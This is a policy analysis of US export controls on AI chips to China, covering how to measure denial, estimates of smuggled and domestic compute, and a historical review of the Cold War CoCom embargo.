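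It is also unclear who coerced whom. From Beijing's perspective, China restricted minerals, and the United States then gave up its block on the H20, its curbs on design software and its ownership rule. By that account, the minerals controls were at least as successful as the chip controls. Both accounts rest on a reported exchange, and the H200 decision has a competing explanation. According to AsiaOne, it followed months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive.

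By the denial standard, the reversals on the H20 and the software mostly restored the access Chinese buyers had before April 2025. The H200 decision gave up more, because it allowed them to buy a class of chip that had been closed to them. So far, Chinese companies have received far fewer of these chips than Washington approved, largely because Beijing has kept them out. Chinese companies may still be able to use the chips that Beijing keeps out of the mainland, in data centres abroad.

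This kind of exchange also favours the side whose goods get used up, because that side can take back its concession more easily. China can let its suspension lapse in January, and American factories will soon need more gallium. Washington can stop H200 sales, but the chips already delivered will keep working for years.

A government can still have good reason to trade away a control. A verifiable limit on China's nuclear forces, for example, might be worth more to American security than keeping the chips from China, and the State Department officials who wanted to trade technology for arms control were making a similar calculation. Access to minerals may also matter a great deal to American arms production. But what the government gets in return should make up for both the capability it releases and the weaker credibility of every remaining control.

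### The case for controlled sales

Supporters of selling the H200 argue that sales can hold China back better than a ban. According to Caputo and Curi, Huang persuaded Trump and Lutnick that supplying less powerful chips would stop China from developing its own alternatives and keep it dependent on the United States. In April 2026, Huang said that conceding the Chinese market "is a disservice to our country" (quoted in Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026).

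The argument depends on how hard it is to change suppliers. Engineers write software and build data centres for a particular family of chips. A company that has used Nvidia chips for ten years would have to rewrite much of its software to move to Huawei's. If Chinese companies stay with Nvidia, Huawei sells fewer chips, earns less for research and gets less help from customers in finding faults. Washington allows some computing power to be sold now in the hope that China will have a weaker chip industry later.

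Dependence would also give Washington leverage, since it could threaten to stop supplies in a future dispute. Sales bring in money too. If the tariff applied to the full price of the $2.4 billion in chips that Nvidia sold last quarter, the government would collect about $600 million. That income is useful but small compared with the military advantage the controls are supposed to protect.

A serious weakness of the dependence argument is that Beijing understands it. Tang and Tran write that China has long tried to reduce its reliance on American technology because deep dependence would be hard to undo. Its import limits let companies use some H200s to relieve their shortage while leaving most of the market to Chinese suppliers. Tang and Tran therefore expect China to rely on the chips only until its own production grows. In their view, allowing the sales helps Chinese companies train advanced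 AI in the short term without achieving the long-term goal of dependence. Beijing's conduct so far supports them, although a year is a short time to judge a strategy meant to work over decades.

The conditions on the sales may make dependence even less likely. American licences require sellers to identify the buyers' downstream users and any prospective remote users. A Chinese official could see this requirement as a channel for American intelligence and prefer a slower Chinese chip. If Washington dropped the conditions, it would have less chance of keeping the chips from military users, although Tang and Tran doubt that it can enforce the conditions inside China.

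Leverage through dependence also tends to weaken over time. A threat to cut off chips is credible only if Washington is willing to carry it out, and each time it does, buyers have more reason to look for alternatives. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project told The Cipher Brief that an autonomous China would pose a greater risk of strategic surprise, which supports selling. But he thought it unrealistic to expect to keep China dependent indefinitely.

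Feith argues that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable American controls, so selling it chips would not stop it from building its own. These examples, like China's early subsidies for its toolmakers, show that China seeks self-sufficiency even without a ban, but a ban may still affect how fast it proceeds. Feith also questions using Nvidia's market share in China as a measure of success, because its chips help Chinese companies build AI models and cloud services that compete with American ones.

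Critics also object to the policy changes themselves. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) says that Washington has ended up with "the worst of both worlds", as the president relaxes controls while Congress tries to tighten them. Companies and governments in the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan cannot plan around a policy that may change within months. Tang and Tran complain that it is still unclear whether the controls are meant to cap China's capability, slow its progress or only influence the conditions in which it develops. Until officials choose among these aims, they cannot judge how many H200s are too many to export.

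Chatham House also thinks that both the Biden and Trump administrations overrate chips, because developers can improve AI through better algorithms as well as more hardware. If that is right, the argument does more to lower the stakes of the dispute than to settle it, because a ban denies China less than its supporters hope, selling chips gives away less, and the threat to withhold them is worth less in a negotiation.

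### Deciding what is for sale

China's minerals notice separates denial from bargaining more clearly. Its first clause bans exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to American military users or for military purposes. Its second clause contains the broader restrictions on gallium and the other materials. Beijing has suspended only the second clause, and the first remains in force, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). An American buyer can therefore tell which restriction is open to negotiation. The division is imperfect, because gallium sold to a civilian company could still end up in a military radar.

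The Trump administration says that Blackwell chips, the more advanced generation that followed the H200, should not go to China. But in April 2025 it barred even the H20, and by December it was allowing the H200. A Chinese buyer could reasonably expect the limit to move again. Feith suggests that some people in Beijing may have resisted the H200 because they were holding out for Blackwells.

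## How to measure whether denial is working

Denial is the capability the target would have had without the controls, minus the capability it has with them. Analysts can estimate the target's actual capability, with difficulty, by counting chips, factories and data centres. Nobody can observe what it would have had without the controls, because the controls exist. Doctors testing a drug have the same problem, since no patient can both take it and go without, but they can give the drug to a thousand patients and a placebo to a thousand others. Analysts have no such comparison group for China.

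### A worked example

Suppose the sender has 20 units of compute and the target has 4. Without the controls, the target would have had 10, and its compute would have doubled every year. The controls have denied it 6 of those 10 units, or 60 percent. The sender's lead is 5 to 1 instead of 2 to 1. The delay is about 1.3 years, because that is how long 4 units take to become 10 at one doubling a year (log₂(10/4) ≈ 1.32).

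The sender cannot tell from these figures whether the loss is large enough. If the use it fears needs 3 units, the target already has enough and denial has failed. If that use needs 8 units, denial has succeeded for now, because the target would have had enough without the controls. If the target's actual compute also doubles every year, that success will last only twelve months, until the target reaches 8 units.

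The results also depend heavily on the 10, the number nobody can observe.

| Target would have had | Share denied | Sender's lead without controls | Delay | Effect if the dangerous use needs 8 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 units | 33% | 3.3 to 1 | 0.6 years | None yet |
| 10 units | 60% | 2 to 1 | 1.3 years | Controls keep the target below 8 |
| 16 units | 75% | 1.25 to 1 | 2 years | Controls keep the target below 8 |

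In every row, an observer would see a sender with 20 units and a target with 4. But in the first row, the target would have fallen short of 8 even without the controls, so the controls did not cause it to fall short.

The controls may also raise the sender's own total. In an analysis of whether to sell China Nvidia's powerful B30A chip, the think tank IFP warned that such sales would leave fewer chips for customers in the United States and elsewhere if factories could not meet demand. If 2 of the 6 units the target lost would have come from the sender's supply, then without the controls the sender would have had only 18 units and a lead of 1.8 to 1. The threshold can also change. If a better training method halves the compute that the dangerous use needs, from 8 units to 4, the target's remaining 4 units are enough, and denial fails even if no chips cross the border.

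### Estimating what would have happened

The most concrete evidence is SMIC's order for its first EUV machine, which was due in 2019 but which a government blocked. In AI Frontiers' counterfactual, SMIC would probably have gone on to buy many more machines, the Chinese government would have put in more money, and SMIC would have outgrown Samsung and Intel to become second only to TSMC in advanced AI chips. SMIC would almost certainly have received the first machine, but the three later steps are guesses. If each had a 70 percent chance given the one before, there was about a one in three chance that all of them would have happened.

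Orders placed after a buyer starts to expect controls are worse evidence of its normal demand, because the buyer may order more than it needs. CSIS reports that in July 2024 the heads of two Dutch toolmakers, ASML and ASM, expected Chinese purchases to fall because customers were struggling to "digest" the equipment they already had. Many of those machines were probably still waiting for installation. An analyst who treated such orders as normal demand would overestimate what China would have bought without the controls.

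Another method is to extend the trend from before the controls and compare it with what followed. CSIS collected the research spending of the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers and found very fast growth both before and after the controls began, with some slowing since 2021. CSIS considers two explanations for the slowdown plausible. The controls may have caused it by cutting these firms off from foreign parts and experts, or Chinese chipmakers may have spent so much on stockpiling foreign tools that they bought fewer Chinese ones, in which case the slowdown will pass.

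The period before the controls is also an imperfect baseline. In 2019 the memory-chip maker YMTC began removing American technology from its production, although no significant American control applied to it at the time. More than 800 people at the company and its suppliers worked on the project. YMTC was reacting to the case of ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company that lost access to American chips in 2018.

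Analysts can also compare chips with industries that faced no controls, as Feith does with solar panels. The toolmaker Naura makes equipment for both, but CSIS points out that chipmaking tools are far more complex. It warns against using such comparisons to make confident claims about what would have happened without controls. China's own plans are another baseline. Its 2015 roadmap called for Chinese-made EUV machines before 2030. If China misses that date, the controls may be the reason, or the plan may never have been realistic.

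Models make their assumptions explicit, but they may measure something narrower than the reader expects. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) compare the performance of restricted and unrestricted chips. They calculate that a recent loosening of the rules could shrink the gap from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold. This gap shows what the rules permit if everyone obeys them and China has no other supplier. It is useful for comparing two versions of a rule, but it does not estimate China's actual loss.

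### Counting the goods that got through

The second half of the subtraction is the target's actual capability, and the difficulty there is deciding what to count. Measures range from the goods the controls restrict to the military power governments worry about. Goods are easier to count, but outcomes such as military power matter more, though they have many causes besides the controls.

Measuring leakage is the most direct way to check whether a control is keeping goods out. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. An H100-equivalent is the amount of hardware that can perform as many operations per second as one Nvidia H100.

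Epoch AI made this estimate in two ways. The first added up the chips that indictments and press investigations described as diverted or missing, then scaled the total up to account for undetected cases. The second multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each was likely to handle. The first method gave a median of about 530,000, and the second about 700,000.

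Most of the uncertainty about the amount of smuggling comes from the share that investigators detect, which Epoch AI puts between 10 and 80 percent. The known cases come to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. If they are all real, the total is about 350,000 at an 80 percent detection rate and 2.8 million at 10 percent. Because the detection rate is so uncertain, a rise in arrests can mean either more smuggling or better policing.

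Trade statistics provide a check that does not depend on arrests. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Estimates are still changing. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 4 December 2026) estimated that the restricted Nvidia chips that had ended up in China used more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. That would be about a million chips if each used as much power as those in xAI's Colossus, the world's leading supercomputer in early 2025.

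Leakage figures count the goods that got past a control, so they don't show how much it kept out. Heavy smuggling can even be a sign that a control is having an effect, because buyers have little reason to use smugglers for goods they can buy legally. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips can resell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. This markup directly measures the extra cost that the denial standard counts.

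### Domestic output

The target country's domestic output shows how far it can replace what it has lost. That output depends heavily on yield, the share of chips produced that work. Kumar and Sahu, in *From Chips to LLMs*, report a yield of about 20 percent for SMIC's 5-nanometre process, which it runs without EUV machines. Raising the yield to 40 percent would double the output of working chips without new machines. Outsiders seldom know the true yield. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, SemiAnalysis uses deliberately low yields in its forecasts and considers it very likely that SMIC can exceed them.

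Chips sold under a Chinese brand may have been made outside China. According to AI Frontiers, a shell company working with Huawei illegally obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC by the end of 2024. Counting those chips as Chinese production would overstate China's manufacturing capacity.

Counting chips also hides differences in quality. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumes that Huawei makes 800,000 AI chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate, and 4 million in 2027. Even then, the total computing power of its chips falls from about 5 percent of Nvidia's to 2 percent. Choosing assumptions that favour the other side is a good way to handle poor data. But the falling share shows only that Nvidia is growing faster, and Huawei would still make five times as many chips in 2027 as in 2025.

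Self-sufficiency is a particularly misleading measure because it rises when imports fall, even if domestic production doesn't grow. Kumar and Sahu report that China's self-sufficiency in AI chips rose from below 10 percent in 2020 to 41 percent in 2025. Suppose a country makes 10 chips and imports 90, making it 10 percent self-sufficient. If a ban stops 75 of the imports, the country becomes 40 percent self-sufficient while still making only 10 chips, and it has a quarter as many chips as before.

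### Total compute

National compute brings all the sources of supply together. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates it by adding four of them.

| Source of China's compute | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal foreign purchases | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
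| Remote use of chips abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The range for the total runs almost exactly from the sum of the four low figures to the sum of the four high figures. That is too wide for a 90 percent range unless all four estimates are wrong in the same direction.

A colleague at ChinaTalk worked independently from the demand side and also arrived at 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The colleague first estimated that the chatbots, business software, surveillance and other services that run on Chinese AI chips would keep 237,000 H100-equivalents running continuously. Chips that serve users are busy perhaps 55 percent of the time, so the services need about 431,000. Training adds 128,000, for a total of roughly 558,000. The colleague then assumed that only 20 percent of China's whole stock is working at any moment, which gives 2.8 million.

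The agreement between the two estimates offers limited reassurance because the demand-side estimate assumes that 20 percent of the stock is working. That figure comes from conversations and the range that other people commonly propose. If the share is 10 percent, the demand-side estimate rises to 5.6 million, and if it is 30 percent, the estimate falls to 1.9 million.

Counting chips in H100-equivalents can also mislead, because it understates what Nvidia's H20s are worth to a company that wants to serve customers. ChinaTalk counts nearly 1.5 million H20s as only about 224,000 H100-equivalents because the H20 is slow at arithmetic. But the H20 has a lot of memory bandwidth, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 for inference, the work of running a finished model for users.

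### One large cluster or a large total

Barath Harithas argues in CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* that national totals are the wrong thing to count. Harithas estimates that the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators (chips specialised for AI) by the end of 2025, and China 4.6 million. Harithas also gives 4.8 million for China and uses that figure to calculate an American lead of 9.5 million, but the itemised Chinese chips add up to about 4.6 million.

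On this argument, a three-to-one American lead matters less than whether China can gather enough chips for one laboratory to match the best American models. When Harithas was writing, the largest American training runs used about 100,000 chips, equal to around 2 percent of China's total. Harithas thinks China could build clusters of that size and possibly keep up as American ones grew to 300,000 or 500,000. China's mix of smuggled, downgraded and domestically made chips would become insufficient only later, when a single leading model needs millions of chips.

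The same reasoning applies in the worked example, where a target with 4 units is far behind but still has more than the 3 it needs. It suits the aim of keeping China from the most advanced AI. Its weak point is the size of the threshold, because a leading laboratory needs compute for experiments and customers as well as for its largest training run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI's compute grew from 103,000 H100-equivalents in 2023 to 1.7 million in 2025, split about evenly between research and serving users. To match the 2025 figure, a Chinese laboratory would need about 60 percent of the compute ChinaTalk estimates China has, including compute abroad.

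China's chips are also hard to combine. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the country's compute as scattered across developers and prone to defects. Chips in a cluster must constantly exchange results, and Kumar and Sahu write that this can take up to half of the chips' time when running a large model. Chinese clusters have slower connections, so doubling the number of chips may yield much less than double the useful work.

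China's total compute still matters for other aims. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) explains that China can train competitive models because it can give a few high-priority projects enough compute. Its limited total restricts how many companies can work at the frontier, how many models they can train at once and how many people can use them. A government that fears one very capable model should therefore measure the largest cluster, while one that wants to slow the spread of AI through China's economy should measure the total.

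The largest known cluster may not be the largest that exists. Harithas suggests that China could hide a large cluster's power use at an aluminium smelter or an industrial park near a dam. Chinese developers are also reportedly training models across several data centres at once. If that works well, the size of any single site will matter less.

### Models, users and weapons

Tests of AI models come closer to what governments care about, but a model's quality depends on algorithms, data and engineers as well as chips. Developers may also have bought the chips before the controls tightened. Kumar and Sahu note that DeepSeek trained its R1 model mainly on Nvidia H800s bought before the rules tightened, so R1 was a poor test of the tighter rules. Test scores also compress differences near the top, just as two students who get 97 and 99 on an easy exam might be much further apart on a harder one.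 Even a gap that really is narrow might have been narrower without the controls.

The scale of use may reveal a shortage that model tests miss. Training a model takes a burst of compute, but serving it to hundreds of millions of people takes compute every day. After releasing R1, DeepSeek had to restrict access to its paid service, presumably because it had too few chips. Yet AI Frontiers cites media reports that up to 80 percent of China's AI chips may be idle. A shortage can exist alongside idle chips because many medium-sized data centres are too unreliable to serve models at scale, and state-owned companies have often run them badly. Low use can also result from low demand. ChinaTalk guesses that Chinese businesses use AI services at about 40 percent of the American level, partly because their software uses AI less.

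Military effect is the measure closest to the official purpose of the controls, but it has the least public evidence. Military AI leaves "essentially no public trace", according to ChinaTalk. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* says it is nearly impossible to verify who is using American chips, or for what, once they are in China. Harithas expects the United States to learn of some major Chinese advances only one to two years after they happen.

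The other measures are poor substitutes here, because Beijing can give the army priority as the supply of chips shrinks. Intelligence agencies may be able to find out whether a particular weapon arrived late or performs badly, but they would still have to show that a chip shortage was the cause.

### Gaps in the data

Even the number of chips sold legally is uncertain. Harithas, using data from SemiAnalysis, counts 790,000 A800 and H800 chips that Nvidia sold to China before the October 2023 rules. ChinaTalk, using data from Epoch AI, counts about 237,500. These sales should be the easiest to trace, because Nvidia is a public company and reports its revenue.

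The dataset in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), drawn from public records, covers an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. About 75 percent of the computing power in the dataset is in the United States and 15 percent is in China. Pilz and colleagues consider the overall distribution broadly representative, although China's share would be too low if Chinese owners disclose less than American ones. The figures also show only where the machines are, and their users may be elsewhere.

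Estimates of China's AI compute differ partly because they define it differently. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share of the world's AI compute at just over 5 percent, while ChinaTalk's estimate is about 14 percent of the same total. The lower figure leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Official Chinese figures need similar care. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao 2025) reports an official total of 788 exaflops in June 2025, where one exaflop is a billion billion operations per second. That total is for 16-bit numbers. An H100 performs roughly a thousandth of an exaflop at that precision, so the total equals about 800,000 H100s. Harithas compares an official Chinese target of 300 exaflops with 8,840 for five American laboratories, a ratio of about 30 to 1. But Harithas rates each H100 at its peak speed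 for 8-bit numbers under favourable conditions, which is four times the 16-bit rate used above. If the Chinese target is for 16-bit numbers, the like-for-like ratio is about 7 to 1.

China has reasons both to overstate and to understate its capabilities. Harithas expects it to conceal weaknesses, such as poor yields, as well as strengths, and suggests that the 300-exaflop target may be a feint. American companies also withhold information. When asked, none of the four major American cloud companies would tell ChinaTalk what share of their compute serves firms headquartered in China. The November 2026 rule on remote access should give officials better information.

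### What a government should state in advance

With so many measures to choose from, officials defending the controls and critics opposing them can nearly always find one that supports their view. Goswami argues in *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes* that governments have to judge denial against their own objectives, which can range from permanent denial to a short delay that brings the target to the negotiating table. To make that possible, a government can state before it imposes a control which capability it wants to deny, the threshold at which denial fails, the date until which denial must last, and the losses it will accept.

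A hypothetical target might read: "No Chinese developer will be able to use 3 million H100-equivalents before the end of 2028, and the controls will cost American and allied companies no more than $10 billion a year in sales." Anyone could check that in 2029, at least roughly. The government should also publish a forecast of how much computing power China would have without the controls. If that forecast is only 2 million H100-equivalents, China staying below 3 million would not show that the controls worked.

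American legislators have proposed thresholds, though not complete statements of this kind. In August 2025 John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), asked the Commerce Department to hold China's total compute to 10 percent of America's. The April draft of his later bill, the *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports Act* (2026), lowers the figure to 5 percent and also counts chips that Chinese companies use remotely in other countries. The bill would require officials to publish their metrics and report to Congress on China's AI hardware after each update.

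Whether China already exceeds such a cap depends on the estimate used. Harithas's chip totals put China at 32 percent of the American level. ChinaTalk's estimate implies at least 16 percent, which assumes that all compute outside China is American. Epoch AI's ownership figures give China about 7 percent as much compute as the five largest American owners combined. All three estimates are above 5 percent, but Epoch AI's is below 10 percent.

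A cap expressed as a ratio also grows with the sender's own compute. If America's total quadruples, China's allowance quadruples too, and China may pass the amount needed for a dangerous use without breaking the rule. A ratio suits the aim of keeping a lead, but keeping China from a particular capability requires an absolute threshold, which officials have to revise as algorithms improve.

The bill's limit on individual chips would bar exporters from selling China any chip more than 10 percent better than the best one Chinese factories make in volumes large enough to meet at least a quarter of demand. Beijing could therefore qualify for better American chips by exaggerating its own production, which would distort the measurement the rule depends on.

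A delay is worth more if the danger is near. ICLE's *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* identifies the central disagreement as whether transformative AI will arrive in two or three years or in a decade or more. A delay of 1.3 years covers much of the first period but little of the second, and within a decade China may have replaced the foreign tools altogether.

One objection to stating a threshold is that the target learns how much it needs and what to hide. The bill partly addresses this by letting officials put sensitive details in a classified annex for Congress. A government could put the threshold in such an annex too, as long as it sets the number before the results come in. Another bill, described in the Office of Rep. Greg Stanton's *Stanton-Led Semiconductor Controls Effectiveness Act Passes House Foreign Affairs Committee Unanimously*, would order federal agencies to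 assess whether the chip controls are having their intended effect. The agencies would first need to know how large an effect the government intended.

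## What the Cold War embargo on the Soviet bloc achieved

CoCom restricted exports to the Soviet bloc for more than forty years, which makes it the longest test of denial. The Soviet Union stayed behind the West in most civilian technology with military uses. But it obtained a great deal of embargoed equipment, and its own economy would have held it back in any case, so researchers still disagree about how much CoCom contributed to the gap.

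### How CoCom worked

CoCom was not based on a treaty, and the CIA described it as a "gentleman's agreement" with no standing in international law. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), a study for Congress, says the founders probably never put their understanding in writing. CoCom began work on 1 January 1950 with seven members and eventually had seventeen, including Japan, Australia and most of NATO. American money helped hold it together at first. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe nearly $6.3 billion in aid, more than three times the value of the region's trade with Eastern Europe.

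The members agreed on separate lists of weapons, nuclear materials and industrial goods. Most of the arguments were about the industrial list, which covered goods with both civilian and military uses, such as computers and jet engines. Members could not sell some of these goods to communist countries, and could sell others only in limited quantities or on condition that the exporting country kept track of how the buyer used them. Each government applied the lists through its own licensing law. The industrial list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, and shrank to 118 by July 1958.

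A government that wanted to sell an embargoed item could ask the other members for an exception. Their representatives met every week in Paris, and a single objection could block a sale. They rarely objected. In 1974 they considered 1,380 requests and turned down 12. In 1977 they turned down 31 of 1,087, and the United States objected to 30 of those 31. Yet about half of all requests came from the United States, whose companies led the world in computers. The yearly value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977.

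These figures make the embargo look weaker than it was, because companies seldom apply for a licence they don't expect to get. The figures also leave out sales that never came before CoCom. Governments sometimes settled awkward cases privately, and about a dozen times in thirty years a member invoked its national interest and went ahead despite an objection.

According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when it kept to a narrow list of military goods, and less well in the 1970s, when exceptions multiplied. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States persuaded the other members to stop granting exceptions for the Soviet Union. In 1987 an expert panel called CoCom "reasonably effective, albeit imperfect" in the National Academies' *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System*. The panel thought CoCom's weakest point was exports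 to non-member countries, which could pass the goods on.

### Estimates of the Western lead

Two of the main estimates come from the Defense Department, which generally favoured strict controls. Maurice Mountain, who ran the department's export control work, wrote in 1978 that controls had contributed to an American lead of two to five years in electronics. He was judging his own programme, and his figure is for the whole lead, not just the part he credited to controls. The second estimate is in a 1985 white paper from the Office of the Secretary of Defense, *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology*. A third is in the National Academies' *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem*, from the same 1987 study as the verdict on CoCom.

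| Source of the estimate | Period | Technology | Western lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain | 1978 | Electronics | 2–5 years |
| Office of the Secretary of Defense | Mid-1970s | Microelectronics | 10–12 years |
| Office of the Secretary of Defense | 1985 | Microelectronics | 4–6 years |
| National Academies | 1987 | Most dual-use technology | 5–10 years |

The two Defense Department estimates are hard to reconcile. Linear interpolation between the white paper's figures gives a lead in microelectronics of about nine years in 1978, almost twice Mountain's highest figure. Electronics is a broader field than microelectronics, which may explain some of the difference. But if officials in the same department differed by four years or more about the size of the lead, nobody could have measured whether CoCom had added two years to it.

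The white paper also says that the Soviet Union had narrowed the gap in nearly all key technologies. The National Academies panel, however, found that the Soviet Union did not appear to be closing the gap in most dual-use technology, though microelectronics may have been an exception.

According to the white paper, Western manufacturing equipment was largely responsible for Soviet progress in microelectronics. Over about ten years, the Soviet Union had acquired more than 2,500 major pieces of it, many of them illegally. This is evidence that the embargo leaked badly and that the embargoed goods mattered. If the equipment accounted for all of this progress, it advanced Soviet microelectronics by about six years, and a tighter embargo would have denied the Soviet Union a great deal. Six years is an upper limit, because Soviet engineers would have made some progress without the equipment, and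 the embargo never covered some of it.

Philip Hanson's 1981 book on Soviet trade and technology does not quantify the embargo's effect. Hanson concludes that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military capabilities because it helped to delay Soviet progress. The evidence since then does not justify a much more confident conclusion.

### What the Soviet Union obtained anyway

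In 1982 John McMahon, the CIA's deputy director, said that about 75 percent of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands had come through Soviet intelligence services. The 1985 white paper adds detail, much of it from the "Farewell" papers, which a KGB officer passed to French intelligence in 1981. Soviet weapons designers sent requests for Western documents and equipment to a central commission. The commission budgeted about half a billion roubles a year (then roughly $1.4 billion) for these requests and assigned them to the KGB, military intelligence, the trade ministry and other collectors. In the late 1970s, the intelligence services and their East European partners handled 60 to 70 percent of the requests that were fully met, and about 90 percent of those that Moscow considered most significant.

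Like other leakage figures, these percentages do not measure how much the embargo kept out. The white paper reports that the Soviet Union fully or partly met about a third of its requests each year and kept pursuing the rest. That figure may be too high, since the collectors had reason to exaggerate their successes to their superiors.

Intelligence officials also estimated that Moscow was paying at least twice the market price for dual-use technology it obtained illegally, according to the National Academies' *An Assessment of U.S. National Security Export Controls*. Under the denial standard, the higher price and the unmet requests both count as results. The panel concluded that the controls hindered Soviet buyers and raised their costs but rarely stopped them completely. It did not know whether the delays had held up any weapons.

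Some of the losses had little to do with CoCom. A spy who photographs a secret radar design, for example, bypasses export licensing entirely. The panel thought espionage did more for Soviet military power than any other channel, and pointed out that export controls cannot prevent it. About 90 percent of the documents Moscow collected were unclassified.

CoCom is more to blame for diversion, the illegal shipment of controlled goods through middlemen. Richard Mueller, a West German trader, once had more than 75 companies for this purpose. In 1983 he tried to send seven large American computers to the Soviet Union through South Africa and West Germany. The Swedish and West German authorities seized much of the shipment, but some of it got through.

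### Why the Soviet Union lagged

The Soviet Union would probably have lagged behind the West in technology even without CoCom. Its factory managers had to meet production quotas, and installing a new machine could mean missing one. Secrecy kept research institutes apart from one another and from the design bureaus that needed their results. *Hard Then, Harder Now* repeats a story from Hanson's book about British exporters of chemical equipment, whose Soviet customers made them rewrite an instruction to open a valve so that it told the worker to use both hands and specified the number of turns.

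Soviet engineers also relied heavily on copying. They modelled their Ryad computers on the IBM 370 and made a version of Intel's 8080A processor with nearly the same part number. A copy starts from a product that is already on sale, and by the time a Soviet factory could produce it in quantity, Western companies had moved on to newer ones. The National Academies panel thought this practice might have preserved the Soviet lag or even widened it. If so, some of the leaks helped keep the Soviet Union behind, and a tighter embargo might have forced its engineers to develop better designs themselves. The white paper's account of microelectronics suggests the opposite, at least for manufacturing equipment.

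Western Europe faced no embargo but also fell behind the United States in computers, so the Soviet lag is not in itself evidence that CoCom worked. In the early 1950s, West Germany, France, Sweden and the Soviet Union had all built working electronic computers, and Britain was a strong second to the United States. Goodman recounts in *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* that the American lead was overwhelming by the mid-1960s. The comparison with Western Europe is rough, and it understates CoCom's effect in one respect, because a French company could normally buy the American computers that France did not make.

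The gap was also smallest in military technology, where the West most wanted a large one. Soviet defence projects had priority for scientists, money and stolen technology. The National Academies panel found that many Soviet weapons in service were as modern as Western ones, although the West generally led in the most advanced systems. Western armies often used older technology than Western businesses did, so a lead of five to ten years in civilian technology could mean a much smaller lead in military technology.

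### The Toshiba–Kongsberg case

The best-known case of a single leak having a large military effect is the sale of milling machinery to the Soviet Union by Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned company. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments* (1987), Toshiba Machine supplied a nine-axis, computer-controlled tool for making ships' propellers, when CoCom allowed no more than two axes. Kongsberg supplied at least some of the software support. The machine went into operation at a Leningrad shipyard in about 1984.

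A submarine's hull and fins leave uneven currents behind them, and each propeller blade makes noise as it passes through these currents. A computer-controlled tool can cut every blade to an exact mathematical shape, without the small flaws that add to the noise. A navy can fit a better propeller to a submarine it already has, whereas most other ways of making a submarine quieter require a new design.

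The Soviet Union could benefit from the machine without understanding or copying it, so its usual weakness in absorbing technology gave the West little protection. The U.S. Naval Institute judged that one or two such machines could make enough propellers to have an enormous effect. The National Academies panel thought that losing a few units of most products would have little military significance, but made an exception for "keystone" equipment, which produces large quantities of other hardware.

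Toshiba's managers knew they were breaking CoCom's rules. Time's *Beware Of Machines in Disguise* describes an investigation commissioned by the parent company, which found that the conspirators had disguised the machines, met in secret and burned records. Toshiba had turned down earlier Soviet requests but agreed after learning that French firms were selling the Soviet Union similar equipment, also in breach of the rules. French officials later excused those sales by saying that the machines were only slightly above the limit and that CoCom did not work very well anyway.

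It is less clear how much damage was done than who was guilty. The United States put the cost of new anti-submarine systems at about $30 billion, but it was seeking damages at the time. Propellers are only one source of submarine noise, and the French machines may already have helped to make them quieter. The U.S. Naval Institute reports that Soviet designers had known about quietening methods for years but made little use of them until the Walker spy ring, a group of Americans who sold naval secrets to Moscow, revealed how noisy Soviet submarines were. The CoCom ban therefore denied the Soviet navy little until it started looking for quieter propellers, and the ban may have failed within a few years of that.

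### Three aims and three verdicts

If CoCom aimed to prevent the Soviet Union from becoming a military rival, it failed, since the Soviet Union threatened NATO for four decades. An embargo on selected goods was never likely to prevent that, given how much Moscow was willing to spend on its armed forces.

If the aim was to keep a technological lead, the West achieved it. CoCom probably contributed, but Western innovation and Soviet planning would have produced a lead without it. Kilcrease rates the Cold War controls a mixed success, which is reasonable on this evidence.

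The case for CoCom is easier to make for particular weapons. Much of the evidence comes from its failures. If a weapon improved soon after the Soviet bloc obtained a restricted item, the lack of that item had probably been holding the weapon back. Under President Nixon, for example, the United States let Bryant Grinder sell the Soviet Union machines for making precision ball bearings. The machines probably helped make Soviet ballistic missiles more accurate, which suggests that withholding them had limited the missiles' accuracy until then.

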